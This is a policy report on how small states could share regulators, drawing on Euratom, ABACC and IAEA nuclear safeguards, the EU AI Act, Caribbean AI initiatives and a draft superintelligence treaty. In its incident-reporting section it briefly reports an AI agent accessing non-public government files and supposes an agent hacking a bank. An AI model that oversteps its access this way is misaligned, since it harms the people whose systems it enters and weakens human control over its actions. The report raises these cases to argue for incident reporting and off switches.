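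In this report's terms, Euratom was a shared regulator. Its members had given common institutions powers that took effect directly in national law, so Euratom could demand records from a company, inspect its plant and penalise it. The IAEA therefore accepted a single Euratom accounting system instead of asking for seven national ones.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Accept the duty to have safeguards | Each state |
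| Collect reports from plant operators and keep central accounts | Euratom |
| Send the IAEA monthly reports of changes in stocks, and descriptions of plants | Euratom |
| Inspect plants | Euratom and the IAEA, often together |
| Conclude whether material is missing | The IAEA, separately from Euratom |
| Consent to individual IAEA inspectors | Euratom and the states |
| Give IAEA inspectors legal immunities | Each state |

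Pooling also saves the IAEA work, because the agency has one set of accounts to check and one correspondent for most questions. The IAEA may make an ad hoc inspection to identify nuclear material entering or leaving the Community, but transfers within the Community are exempt. A shipment of fuel from Belgium to Germany therefore brings fewer checks than one from Belgium to Japan.

The IAEA protected its independence in several ways. It verifies Euratom's findings, and Article 3 requires it to make its own measurements and observations in doing so. Euratom has to tell it in advance what each inspection will cover, so that the IAEA can choose which ones to attend. Afterwards Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers for the inspections that IAEA staff attended and inspection reports for the others. Under the original rules, IAEA inspectors worked largely by watching Euratom's inspectors, but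 they could take measurements themselves if this was urgent, essential and unforeseeable. If Euratom repeatedly rejected the IAEA's proposed inspectors, the matter would go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

Under the agreement, the IAEA and Euratom agree on a maximum number of IAEA inspection days for each plant, taking Euratom's own inspections into account. This maximum holds only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and carrying out its share of the inspections. If Euratom's work deteriorated, the IAEA could ask for more days. Small states that want an international body to rely on their shared regulator could offer it similar terms, since the body would then risk little by trusting them at the start.

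The IAEA's Board can report to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, but it must first give Euratom or the state concerned a chance to reassure it. The agreement uses the phrase "in so far as either Party is individually concerned" for such cases, and it does not say in general whether Euratom or the state is responsible for a failure. However, Article 1 places the duty to accept safeguards on the states, so a government could not easily blame a gap in the accounts on Euratom alone.

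### The 1992 partnership

For nearly two decades, the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates did much of the same work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, describe the wasted effort in *Safeguards in the European Union*, an article in the agency's bulletin. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries, and the two officials assumed Euratom took at least as many. About half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were even developing separate video surveillance systems. One plant that made fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides required 650 person-days of IAEA inspection a year.

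In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and a European commissioner signed the New Partnership Approach, which ended the practice of having one team watch the other. Under its main principle, "one job, one person", an inspector from either side carries out a task, and quality checks allow the other side to use the result. At ordinary power reactors, for example, a single inspector from either organisation can make the quarterly visits. Euratom may install and remove the IAEA's sealed cameras, which carry devices that show where they have been. Staff from both organisations then review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

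The IAEA's inspection work in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Part of the drop came from two large plants closing, but inspection work also fell at one German fuel plant that stayed open, from 450 days to 65. The IAEA redirected some of the time it saved to the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

Blix told the Board in June 1992 that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not an arrangement that amounted to delegating the IAEA's safeguards tasks. The IAEA shared inspection work with Euratom but still had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions, much as ICAO lets a state delegate tasks but not responsibility. It could share the work because Euratom had more than 30 years of experience, its own laboratories and inspectors who were in some plants continuously. Thorstensen and Chitumbo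 thought the approach could work elsewhere only if the necessary technical capabilities existed. A group of small states that pools its work because it lacks experts would have trouble meeting that condition, at least in its first years.

### What Luxembourg and Malta still do themselves

Luxembourg and Malta have no nuclear power stations, and neither has to run a full accounting system for the IAEA. A hospital or company in Luxembourg that holds nuclear material reports to Euratom, which passes the information to the IAEA. A new Euratom member joins the 1973 agreement once its government gives notice that it has completed its domestic procedures and Euratom gives notice that it is ready to apply its safeguards there. Any earlier agreement between that state and the IAEA is then suspended. Malta joined this way after it entered the European Union in 2004.

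Some duties stay with the government even so:

- It gives the IAEA and its staff the necessary privileges and immunities in national law, and makes sure that inspectors can do their work.
- It extends to IAEA officials the same protection against claims for nuclear damage that its own nationals enjoy, a duty it shares with Euratom.
- It responds if the Board of Governors calls on it to take urgent action.
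- It declares any plan to use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine engines, and makes clear that none of it will go into weapons. This is hardly a live question in Valletta.

The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme alongside its declared sites. An ordinary safeguards agreement mainly lets the IAEA check material that a state has declared, while the protocol also helps it look for undeclared material and activities. Euratom's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) names thirteen states as parties, including Luxembourg, as well as Euratom and the IAEA. Malta joined later.

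The protocol divides the declarations between Euratom and its member states according to what each can know. Euratom reports on matters close to its existing accounts, such as uranium mines and exempted material. Each state has to describe nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also has to let inspectors visit places that are not ordinary nuclear sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. Luxembourg's answers may be short, but an official has to check the country's laboratories and engineering firms before signing that none does such work, and needs the legal power to ask them.

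A government can entrust even its own share of the declarations to the European Commission, which acts for Euratom, by informing the other parties in a side letter. Several members have done this. The larger nuclear countries have less reason to, and some, such as Finland and Sweden, run national accounting systems alongside Euratom's.

Luxembourg got these safeguards as a by-product of Euratom, which its neighbours built to develop a nuclear industry, bring Western Europe closer together and monitor West Germany. Several of those neighbours could have run a competent national inspectorate. Ozga (2001), a doctoral thesis on nuclear control, notes that control was only part of the programme in such regional bodies, and that governments protected their sovereignty by giving up measures they thought desirable. A small state that can join such a body gains a lot while contributing little, as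 Montserrat does under British aviation oversight. But the OECS and the Pacific islands have no such neighbour running an inspectorate they could join.

### ABACC, a body built by two rivals

The IAEA also works with a second regional body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 and which is based in Rio de Janeiro. Both countries had plenty of nuclear engineers. Each had built uranium enrichment plants outside full international safeguards, partly under military rule, and each had wondered what the other intended.

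ABACC keeps a common accounting system and sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. In December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement similar to Euratom's, under which the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings and draws its own conclusions. Neither country belonged to the NPT at the time. After Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, the IAEA accepted the existing agreement as meeting their obligations under Article III, so neither had to negotiate a new one.

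Other governments have since also given ABACC some recognition. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed one, but the group agreed to accept, for the time being, a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board instead. In practice, this exception suited the two countries.

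Euratom and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine agency, are credible partly because of suspicion between their members. An Argentine inspector has good reason to look carefully at a Brazilian enrichment plant, and in the 1960s a Dutch or French official would have felt much the same about a German one. Small states that share a regulator to save staff are usually friends, or compete for the same customers, as the five states that sell citizenship do. Outsiders could reasonably doubt that such a group would report one of its own members, and would want more independent checks than the IAEA makes alongside Euratom or ABACC.

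### The small quantities protocol

Most countries have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material. For them, the IAEA offers a simpler arrangement than a regional body. The small quantities protocol, which the IAEA standardised in 1974 as an addition to the normal safeguards agreement, suspends most of the detailed duties while a state keeps its nuclear material below certain limits and has none in a reactor or similar facility. The limits are the same amounts that Euratom can have exempted under its agreement, including one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, counted by a formula, and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

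Under the original text, the state did not have to send the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not carry out its usual verification. The state still had to have an accounting system in principle, report imports and exports, and give notice about six months before bringing nuclear material into a facility. These duties created almost no work for a ministry with two or three scientists.

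The original protocol also left the IAEA knowing very little about nuclear material in these countries. It had no inventory to start from, so it had to take each government's word that the country was within the limits. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which nuclear disarmament campaigners publish, says in *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* that states should replace the original protocol, or rescind it if they no longer qualify. The limit of ten tonnes of natural uranium is not trivial, because the IAEA treats that as roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, after a great deal of processing.

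Saudi Arabia, which is neither small nor poor, also benefited from the protocol. It kept the original version while it planned nuclear power stations. In September 2023 its energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference that the country would give up the protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), and it has since done so.

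The IAEA Board of Governors revised the standard text of the small quantities protocol in September 2005. A state that has a nuclear facility, or has decided to build one, no longer qualifies for the protocol. States that do qualify must send the IAEA an initial report on their nuclear material, allow inspections, and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility. The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each of those governments had to agree to it through an exchange of letters.

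According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had the original small quantities protocol at the end of June 2025, about twenty years after it was revised, and 86 had the revised version. These 99 states were just over half of the 191 with safeguards agreements, and far more than Euratom and ABACC cover together.

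The IAEA has responded by withholding its annual conclusion on whether a state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. For 2024 it drew that conclusion for 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the original protocol. The IAEA explains that it has no first report from them and no right to verify, and that too much time has passed since 2005 to overlook this. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that in June 2026 the IAEA still could not draw conclusions for the remaining states, and urged them to update or rescind their protocols. The practical risk is probably slight for most of these states, since they have nothing to divert. They also lose little by delaying, as with overdue reports under Resolution 1540.

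In the year to June 2025, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines adopted the revised text and brought an Additional Protocol into force, and Nauru signed one. Their officials now face more paperwork than the original protocol required. The IAEA's COMPASS programme helps governments build up their accounting systems and authorities, and its staff took part in events for Micronesia and the Solomon Islands.

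IAEA documents routinely refer to a "State or regional authority", so a shared Caribbean or Pacific office would fit its procedures, but no group of small states has set one up. A country with a revised small quantities protocol may have only a few entries in its nuclear material accounts and rare inspections, and sharing that work would hardly justify a regional treaty.

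## Shared oversight of AI in the European Union and the Caribbean

The European Union, which took over nuclear accounting for Luxembourg and Malta through Euratom, now does something similar for AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine the developers of the most capable AI models on behalf of all 27 members. Caribbean governments are at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 a regional task force recommended common policies and a coordinating body, but not a regulator with legal power.

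### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their products. An AI system is the finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission entrusts this work to its AI Office, which is part of its staff, not a separate agency. National authorities supervise most AI systems.

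| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Supervise developers of general-purpose models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Review the Commission's fines | The EU's Court of Justice |
| Supervise most AI systems and enforce the bans on certain uses | National authorities |
| Set penalties for breaches involving AI systems | Each member, up to EU maximums |
| Approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems | Each member's notifying authority |

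Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have been legally required to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

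The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. They allow it to act in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself and ask for access to the source code.
3. It can order the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
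4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office is not large for this job. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and the office had a little over 125 in 2025. It also runs research and innovation programmes, so only some of these staff supervise models. Still, no small member state could assemble such a team alone.

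In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are used in areas such as hiring and policing, or built into products such as medical devices, and supervising them will be much of the national authorities' work. Moving supervision to Brussels helps the smallest members most, and in its November 2025 proposal for the package the Commission also sought to make the AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

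### What the smallest members still had to set up

Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus each have fewer than a million people. The AI Act spares them the hardest part of AI regulation, since they don't have to hire people who can test a frontier model, negotiate access with its developer or defend a large fine in court. But Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use. One office may do both jobs. It needs staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety, and the government must report to the Commission on the office's resources every two years.

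Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg mostly turned to existing offices. Malta relied mainly on its data protection commissioner and its Digital Innovation Authority, created in 2018 for blockchain and other new technologies. Cyprus chose its communications commissioner. In December 2024, Luxembourg's government proposed a bill that would make its data protection commission the main authority, alongside the existing regulators for finance and other sectors.

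Members had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most of the 27 missed the deadline. Germany was among them, so a shortage of officials cannot be the only explanation. Governments also had to decide which of several regulators would get the new powers, and many needed an act of parliament. The Commission's work on models continued despite the delay, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member. The Eastern Caribbean's aviation authority, by contrast, had to wait for each state's laws.

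The Act also helps small authorities with the work they keep:

- An authority that cannot get the information it needs about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.
- Members can call on a scientific panel of independent experts, though they may have to pay.
- If one member restricts a dangerous system and neither the Commission nor another member objects within three months, the others must act against it too. Malta can therefore rely on an investigation carried out in France.
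- Members may jointly run the "sandboxes" in which companies test new systems under supervision.

But the Act does not provide for two member states to name one joint national authority. Cyprus and Malta can share experts and tests, but each needs its own authority, and the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for failing to name one.

### What the Caribbean AI Task Force recommends

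The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body based in Trinidad, created the Caribbean AI Task Force to run for one year. Its more than 35 members came from governments, regulators, universities, companies and non-profits. They published an interim report in December 2025 and launched their *Final Report* (2026) at a forum in Trinidad on 23 and 24 July.

The Task Force made seven recommendations, and the second deals with governance. It has five parts:

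1. CARICOM should develop a regional framework based on the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.
2. The framework should set minimum standards for transparency, for classifying risks and for government purchases of AI, while letting states carry them out in their own way.
3. Governments should designate or strengthen an existing regional body to provide "ongoing oversight and coordination".
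4. More states should use UNESCO's method for assessing how ready they are for AI.
5. The framework should require checks on how well AI systems work for different Caribbean languages, dialects and groups before governments use them. CARICOM should also build a shared capacity to detect AI-generated disinformation.

The third part comes closest to a shared regulator, but the Task Force does not propose that the body license, inspect or fine anyone. Elsewhere it suggests using existing organisations, such as CARICOM IMPACS and the Caribbean Development Bank, to share regulatory staff and assess risks together. That would be a shared inspectorate at most, and the Task Force does not say what would happen if a government ignored the inspectorate's findings. Nor does it say who would enforce the checks that the fifth part would "require".

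In its seventh recommendation, the Task Force asks the region only to "evaluate the case" for an AI instrument covering all of CARICOM. It wants CARICOM to take a common position in UN talks on AI and to seek mutual recognition with groups such as the OECS and the Pacific Islands Forum.

The result is more modest than some people had expected. In September 2025 the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that the Task Force would deliver model legislation, but the final report contains none. When the interim report came out, the Caribbean Telecommunications Union promised a detailed implementation roadmap, but the Task Force decided not to cost its proposals or design the financing, and left the sequence of steps to governments and regional institutions. It also rejected a uniform model for all members because they differ so much in size and capacity. Another model law might not have achieved much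 anyway, since few CARICOM governments are known to have enacted the one on the arms trade.

The Task Force overstates how far behind the region is. It describes CARICOM as the only comparable bloc without a binding collective instrument on AI, but only two of the ten instruments it lists from other regions are binding, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. The others are strategies, declarations, principles and voluntary guidance. CARICOM could match most other regions by adopting a declaration, but that would change little for companies or citizens.

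A more serious obstacle in the Caribbean is the lack of national regulators to build on. Luxembourg and Malta could give AI work to established data protection offices. By the Task Force's count, eleven of CARICOM's fifteen members have passed data protection acts, but only the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica clearly have both a law in force and a working commissioner. Trinidad and Tobago has brought only part of its 2011 act into force and has no functioning regulator. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 but never brought it into force.

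None of the Caribbean Community's fifteen member states has a binding AI law, and none had adopted a national AI strategy by early 2026. Jamaica, which ranks highest among them in the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of government readiness, was still drafting its national policy in October, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI creating workforce and 'businesses of one'* (2026). A shared regulator would need common rules to enforce, and the member states have not written any yet.

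### Endorsements, speeches and workshops

In July 2026, CARICOM's trade council, a committee of ministers, endorsed UNESCO's Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap. UNESCO drew up the roadmap in 2021 and updated it in 2024, after consulting more than 1,000 people. The roadmap sets out policy directions for governments but has no legal force, even with the ministers' endorsement.

On 1 September the Jamaican minister Andrew Wheatley told a conference of Commonwealth parliamentarians that a "shared CARICOM framework is needed", based on UNESCO's recommendation on ethics. His main argument, as reported in the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026), was that one CARICOM position would carry more weight in international talks than 15 separate ones. He also wanted the region to work together on data protection,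 infrastructure and AI that understands Caribbean languages. Foreign ministries could agree on a common position without creating a shared regulator.

NBC SVG's *SVG to host regional workshop on National AI Agendas* announced a workshop in Saint Vincent from 17 to 19 November 2026, run by the country's telecommunications regulator and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Organisers invited delegates from 14 countries. The programme gave one day each to national AI agendas, data collection, and the changing role of telecommunications regulators. The last topic could matter for shared oversight of AI, since the Eastern Caribbean already has a shared telecommunications authority, but the announcement did not mention a joint AI regulator.

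Some Caribbean governments also take part in a wider Latin American process. In June, ministers and officials adopted the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) and a roadmap on governance and regulation for 2026 and 2027. This roadmap is separate from UNESCO's Caribbean one. According to EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit*, the English- and Dutch-speaking Caribbean sent six delegations, but only those from Barbados, Jamaica and Saint Vincent represented independent states. A single regional framework will be harder to agree on if CARICOM members follow different roadmaps.

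Caribbean Futures' *Safeguarding Caribbean Culture and Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a private policy brief, went further than any of these official texts by calling on CARICOM to set up a body that would develop binding regional standards. The body would write the standards, but some authority would still have to enforce them.

CARICOM's recent work on cybersecurity suggests what its governments are likely to accept for AI. In November 2026 its security ministers endorsed an updated regional action plan and told CARICOM IMPACS to coordinate it (CARICOM, 2026). The plan has a steering committee and specialised sub-committees. A similar regional coordinator for AI could start work without a new treaty.

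### The Pacific

The Pacific Islands Forum has not gone that far. The main text of its *Forum Communiqué* (2025), which leaders agreed in Honiara in September 2025, does not mention AI. The leaders endorsed a regional approach to undersea cables, data storage and cloud services, along with an action plan and a governance framework for digital transformation. They also called for regional action on the harm that social media does to young people. These priorities are reasonable for islands where a single cable may carry most internet traffic, and shared data storage would need some common rules. But the Caribbean AI Task Force hopes that CARICOM and the Forum can recognise each other's AI standards, and the Forum has none.

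### Data centres in Trinidad and Tobago

Most small states have no AI developers to regulate, so a national AI authority could seem pointless. Trinidad and Tobago may soon be an exception. On 10 July 2026 its government signed memorandums of understanding with two American companies (Associated Press, *Trinidad and Tobago signs agreements with US companies*, 2026). The accounting and consulting firm Ernst and Young would work with other companies to develop a 300-megawatt (MW) data centre. Hummingbird AI Holdings, based in Florida, proposed a separate 150 MW AI facility.

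Neither company has committed to building a data centre. The Hummingbird memorandum covers "preliminary cooperation, due diligence and coordination", and Ernst and Young still needs partners. The government promised to examine the environmental, technical and regulatory concerns before any construction, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed* (2026). A column in the same newspaper, *About those AI data centres* (2026), argued that the projects were too preliminary to justify either the hopes or the fears about them. The fears are mostly about electricity and about water, which is already scarce on the islands.

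The government also claims to have equipped a "Tier 4" data centre at an undisclosed location. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret* (2026) describes this as the most powerful type. But tiers normally measure how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails, so the rating is little help in judging whether the site could train AI models.

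The smaller of the two proposed sites, at 150 MW, could run 100,000 AI chips if each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 70 hours. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure would depend on the chips and on how much of the site worked on one model. But even a site several times less efficient could pass the threshold within weeks, so a country of about 1.4 million people could host the training of models that the EU treats as a systemic risk.

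Trinidad and Tobago has a ministry responsible for AI, and officials and academics met in February 2026 to review a national roadmap (University of the West Indies, 2026). The country does not yet have an AI law that would let an inspector ask what a data centre's customers are training. Its planning and environmental authorities can oversee a data centre's buildings, power and water, but not the models trained there.

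The AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its servers are. If a company trained a model in Trinidad and sold access to it in the EU, the AI Office could demand documents from the company and test the model. Trinidad's government would have no comparable right to the information, even though the training took place there.

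## Which conditions of an AI agency a shared regulator could meet

Several designs for an international AI agency would require members to have a law on AI training, which Trinidad and Tobago does not yet have. None of the drafts forbids a few small states from complying through one regulator, though most do not address the possibility. A shared regulator could handle licensing, chip accounts and fines, but each state would still need its own act, police and prosecutors.

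### What the proposals ask of national law

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would "certify state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)" by checking that a state's rules on civilian AI meet shared standards and that the state enforces them. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe the penalty for failing. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI systems from uncertified places, and might stop selling specialised chips to those places.

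The short account does not discuss regional bodies. The word "jurisdiction" could cover a group of states with one law, and the US aviation regulator downgraded six Eastern Caribbean states as a unit in 2020. But the penalty would probably not worry most small island states, since they export few goods that contain AI and buy few advanced chips. Their parliaments would have little more reason to act quickly than they had under Resolution 1540.

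The most exact list of duties is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China, and admit that the political will for it does not exist. Each party would have to do the following:

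- Article I: It "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders.
- Article IV: It bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and reports any run above 10²² before it starts.
- Article V: Within 120 days it moves every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. It sends the agency a register of them and updates it at least every 90 days.
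- Article VII: It accepts continuous checks at those sites.
- Article IX: It "creates or empowers a domestic agency" to penalise banned research, and passes the statutes this requires.
- Article X: It admits inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the agency's council, and protects whistleblowers.

States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips, so these duties work as legislative conditions.

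None of these articles mentions a regional authority. Six states could each pass an act naming the same office as their "domestic agency", and the wording does not require the agency to belong to one state alone. But a suspicious government could read "domestic" literally, so it would be better to settle the point before the treaty takes effect. The commentary does allow for one unusual arrangement, in which Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does with the IAEA.

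*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same central prohibition as the 2025 version, and its *Article IX* also requires a "domestic agency". Its *Article III* gives every party a seat in a conference that elects the council and adopts the budget, where small states could press for a clause on shared regulators. The 2025 version starts with a council of the United States and China, each with a veto, so small states would depend on the goodwill of those two governments to get such a clause.

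The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is an existing treaty and the easiest to reconcile with a shared regulator. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate one or more independent mechanisms, with adequate powers, expertise and resources, to oversee compliance. The article doesn't say that a mechanism must be national, so several parties could designate the same one. The European Union is the only regional organisation that the convention allows to become a party. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* dates the European Parliament's vote in favour of joining to 11 March 2026.

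However, the convention gives a regulator little to enforce against a data centre. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, it covers AI in the public sector and lets each state decide how far its obligations bind companies. It also exempts national security. The research institute GPPi counts the discretion over companies and the national security exemption among the key compromises of the negotiations.

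Newer proposals do not yet set legislative conditions. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar (2026), *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists a Turkish proposal for a UN convention, and German and Singaporean calls for mandatory testing and incident reporting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to agree on a framework within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua (2026), *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes the UN's technology envoy as saying the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

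Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization by treaty in July, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). China says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne (2026), *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*), which differs from licensing and inspection.

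### Six functions

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that a domestic regulator is best placed to enforce rules and a multilateral body to verify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chips. A domestic regulator has legal authority over companies on its territory but limited reach beyond it. A shared regulator would be a domestic regulator in this sense, because its power in each state would come only from that state's law.

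| Function | Pooling that would do | Needs a national act or court |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prohibition | Common text, annexed to each act | Offences, prosecution and trial |
| Licences for training runs and data centres | Shared regulator | Its power to license there; land, water and electricity |
| Chip register | Shared inspectorate | Owners' duty to declare; customs seizures |
| Inspectors' access | Regional coordinator | Entry, immunities and police help |
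| Incident reports | Regional coordinator | Companies' duty to report; protection of whistleblowers |
| Penalties and appeal | Shared regulator and regional tribunal | Prison, confiscation and collection of unpaid fines |

#### Criminal prohibition

The offence should be worded the same everywhere so that one island can extradite a suspect to another. An agreement printed in a schedule to each act, as for the Eastern Caribbean's citizenship regulator, would keep the wording the same.

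Changing thresholds are harder to implement. Under the MIRI draft, the agency's director-general could lower a training limit at once if delay was dangerous, and the change would last thirty days without the council's approval. Six parliaments cannot amend their statutes that fast. They could instead make it a crime to train a model above the current limit without a licence, and let the shared regulator publish the limit. A court might object to a crime whose terms a foreign official can change immediately, so the act should punish only people who had notice of the change.

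The ban on research is more delicate, since it would cover funding, teaching and publishing. Most constitutions protect free expression, and if a court on one island ruled against the ban, that state could be in breach of the treaty while its neighbours complied.

#### Licensing

Small states would gain most from pooling licensing, because the work is rare and technical. For a training run above the lower threshold, the MIRI draft requires the applicant to submit all the training code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved, and bars any technique not on an approved list. A small state might receive two such applications a year, too few to keep a specialist busy.

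A shared office would still be far smaller than the EU's AI Office, and it would need the agency's help to judge a new training method. It also could not approve a run alone, because US and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each one in writing. But its refusal would be final under the islands' law unless the applicant won an appeal.

#### The chip register

Together, the six states would have to send the agency at least 24 registers a year, most of them blank. One office could compile them all, as Euratom keeps its members' nuclear accounts. Shipments between the islands would still be checked, unlike nuclear material moving within Euratom, because the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval even for a transfer within one country.

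The islands might acquire chips sooner than they expect. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A pool with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to go on the register, and the state that housed it would be responsible for chips that all six states used.

#### Inspectors' access

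A regional official can book flights, keep the list of approved inspectors and send an engineer with them. But only the state can admit foreigners, give them legal immunities and order its police to open a locked building. A 24-hour deadline leaves no time for a cabinet meeting, so the act must grant these powers in advance and provide for a judge on call if the constitution requires a warrant.

As an example of accessible siting, the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Some outer Pacific islands would not meet this condition.

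#### Incident reporting

Every state needs to report incidents, even one without a data centre, because the victims may be far from the developer. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government statistics portal (Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that if an AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, the laboratory should pay. She also wanted an off switch to be a condition of purchase (Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*). Six governments buying together would have a better chance of getting an off switch.

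One regional desk could receive incident reports, remove confidential details and pass the reports on. Guterres wants countries to learn from near misses as well as accidents, and a regional desk would receive more reports of both than any one island would. The envoy cited a World Bank report that counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

A regional or international channel is also safer for whistleblowers than a national one. On an island of 12,000 people, an official could probably guess who had complained about the only data centre. National law still has to forbid retaliation and void any confidentiality agreement that would silence a whistleblower. The MIRI draft would also require parties to offer asylum, which only a state can grant.

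#### Penalties and appeal

A shared regulator can impose fines, with a right of appeal to a regional tribunal, but it cannot imprison anybody. If a company ignores a fine, a national court has to enforce it by seizing property, so each state's act should treat an unpaid fine as a court judgment.

Six separate court systems could also interpret the common text differently. The six independent OECS members already share a Supreme Court, which would reduce this risk. Pacific states would have to name a court or accept some inconsistency.

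### An invented example: six islands and one data centre

The states and companies here are invented, and the thresholds come from the MIRI draft. Six island states, A to F, have joined the agency. Island A has a 200 MW data centre. Assuming the same power use and speed per chip as in the estimate for Trinidad, the centre has 133,000 AI chips and could pass the lower threshold in about three minutes and the upper one in just over five hours. At the 2025 price of an H100, the chips would cost about $4 billion, more than any of the six independent OECS states produces in a year. Island B's university owns 24 chips. The other four islands have nothing to declare.

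#### With a shared regulator

The six set up a regulator on Island C with nine specialists, and each state keeps one contact official at home.

1. Application. A developer wants to rent 2,000 of the chips for about a week and train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half the upper limit. The regulator checks the code, the data and the arithmetic. It sends the file to the agency, whose American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing. The regulator then issues a licence under Island A's act. If it had refused, the developer could not have tried Island B instead.
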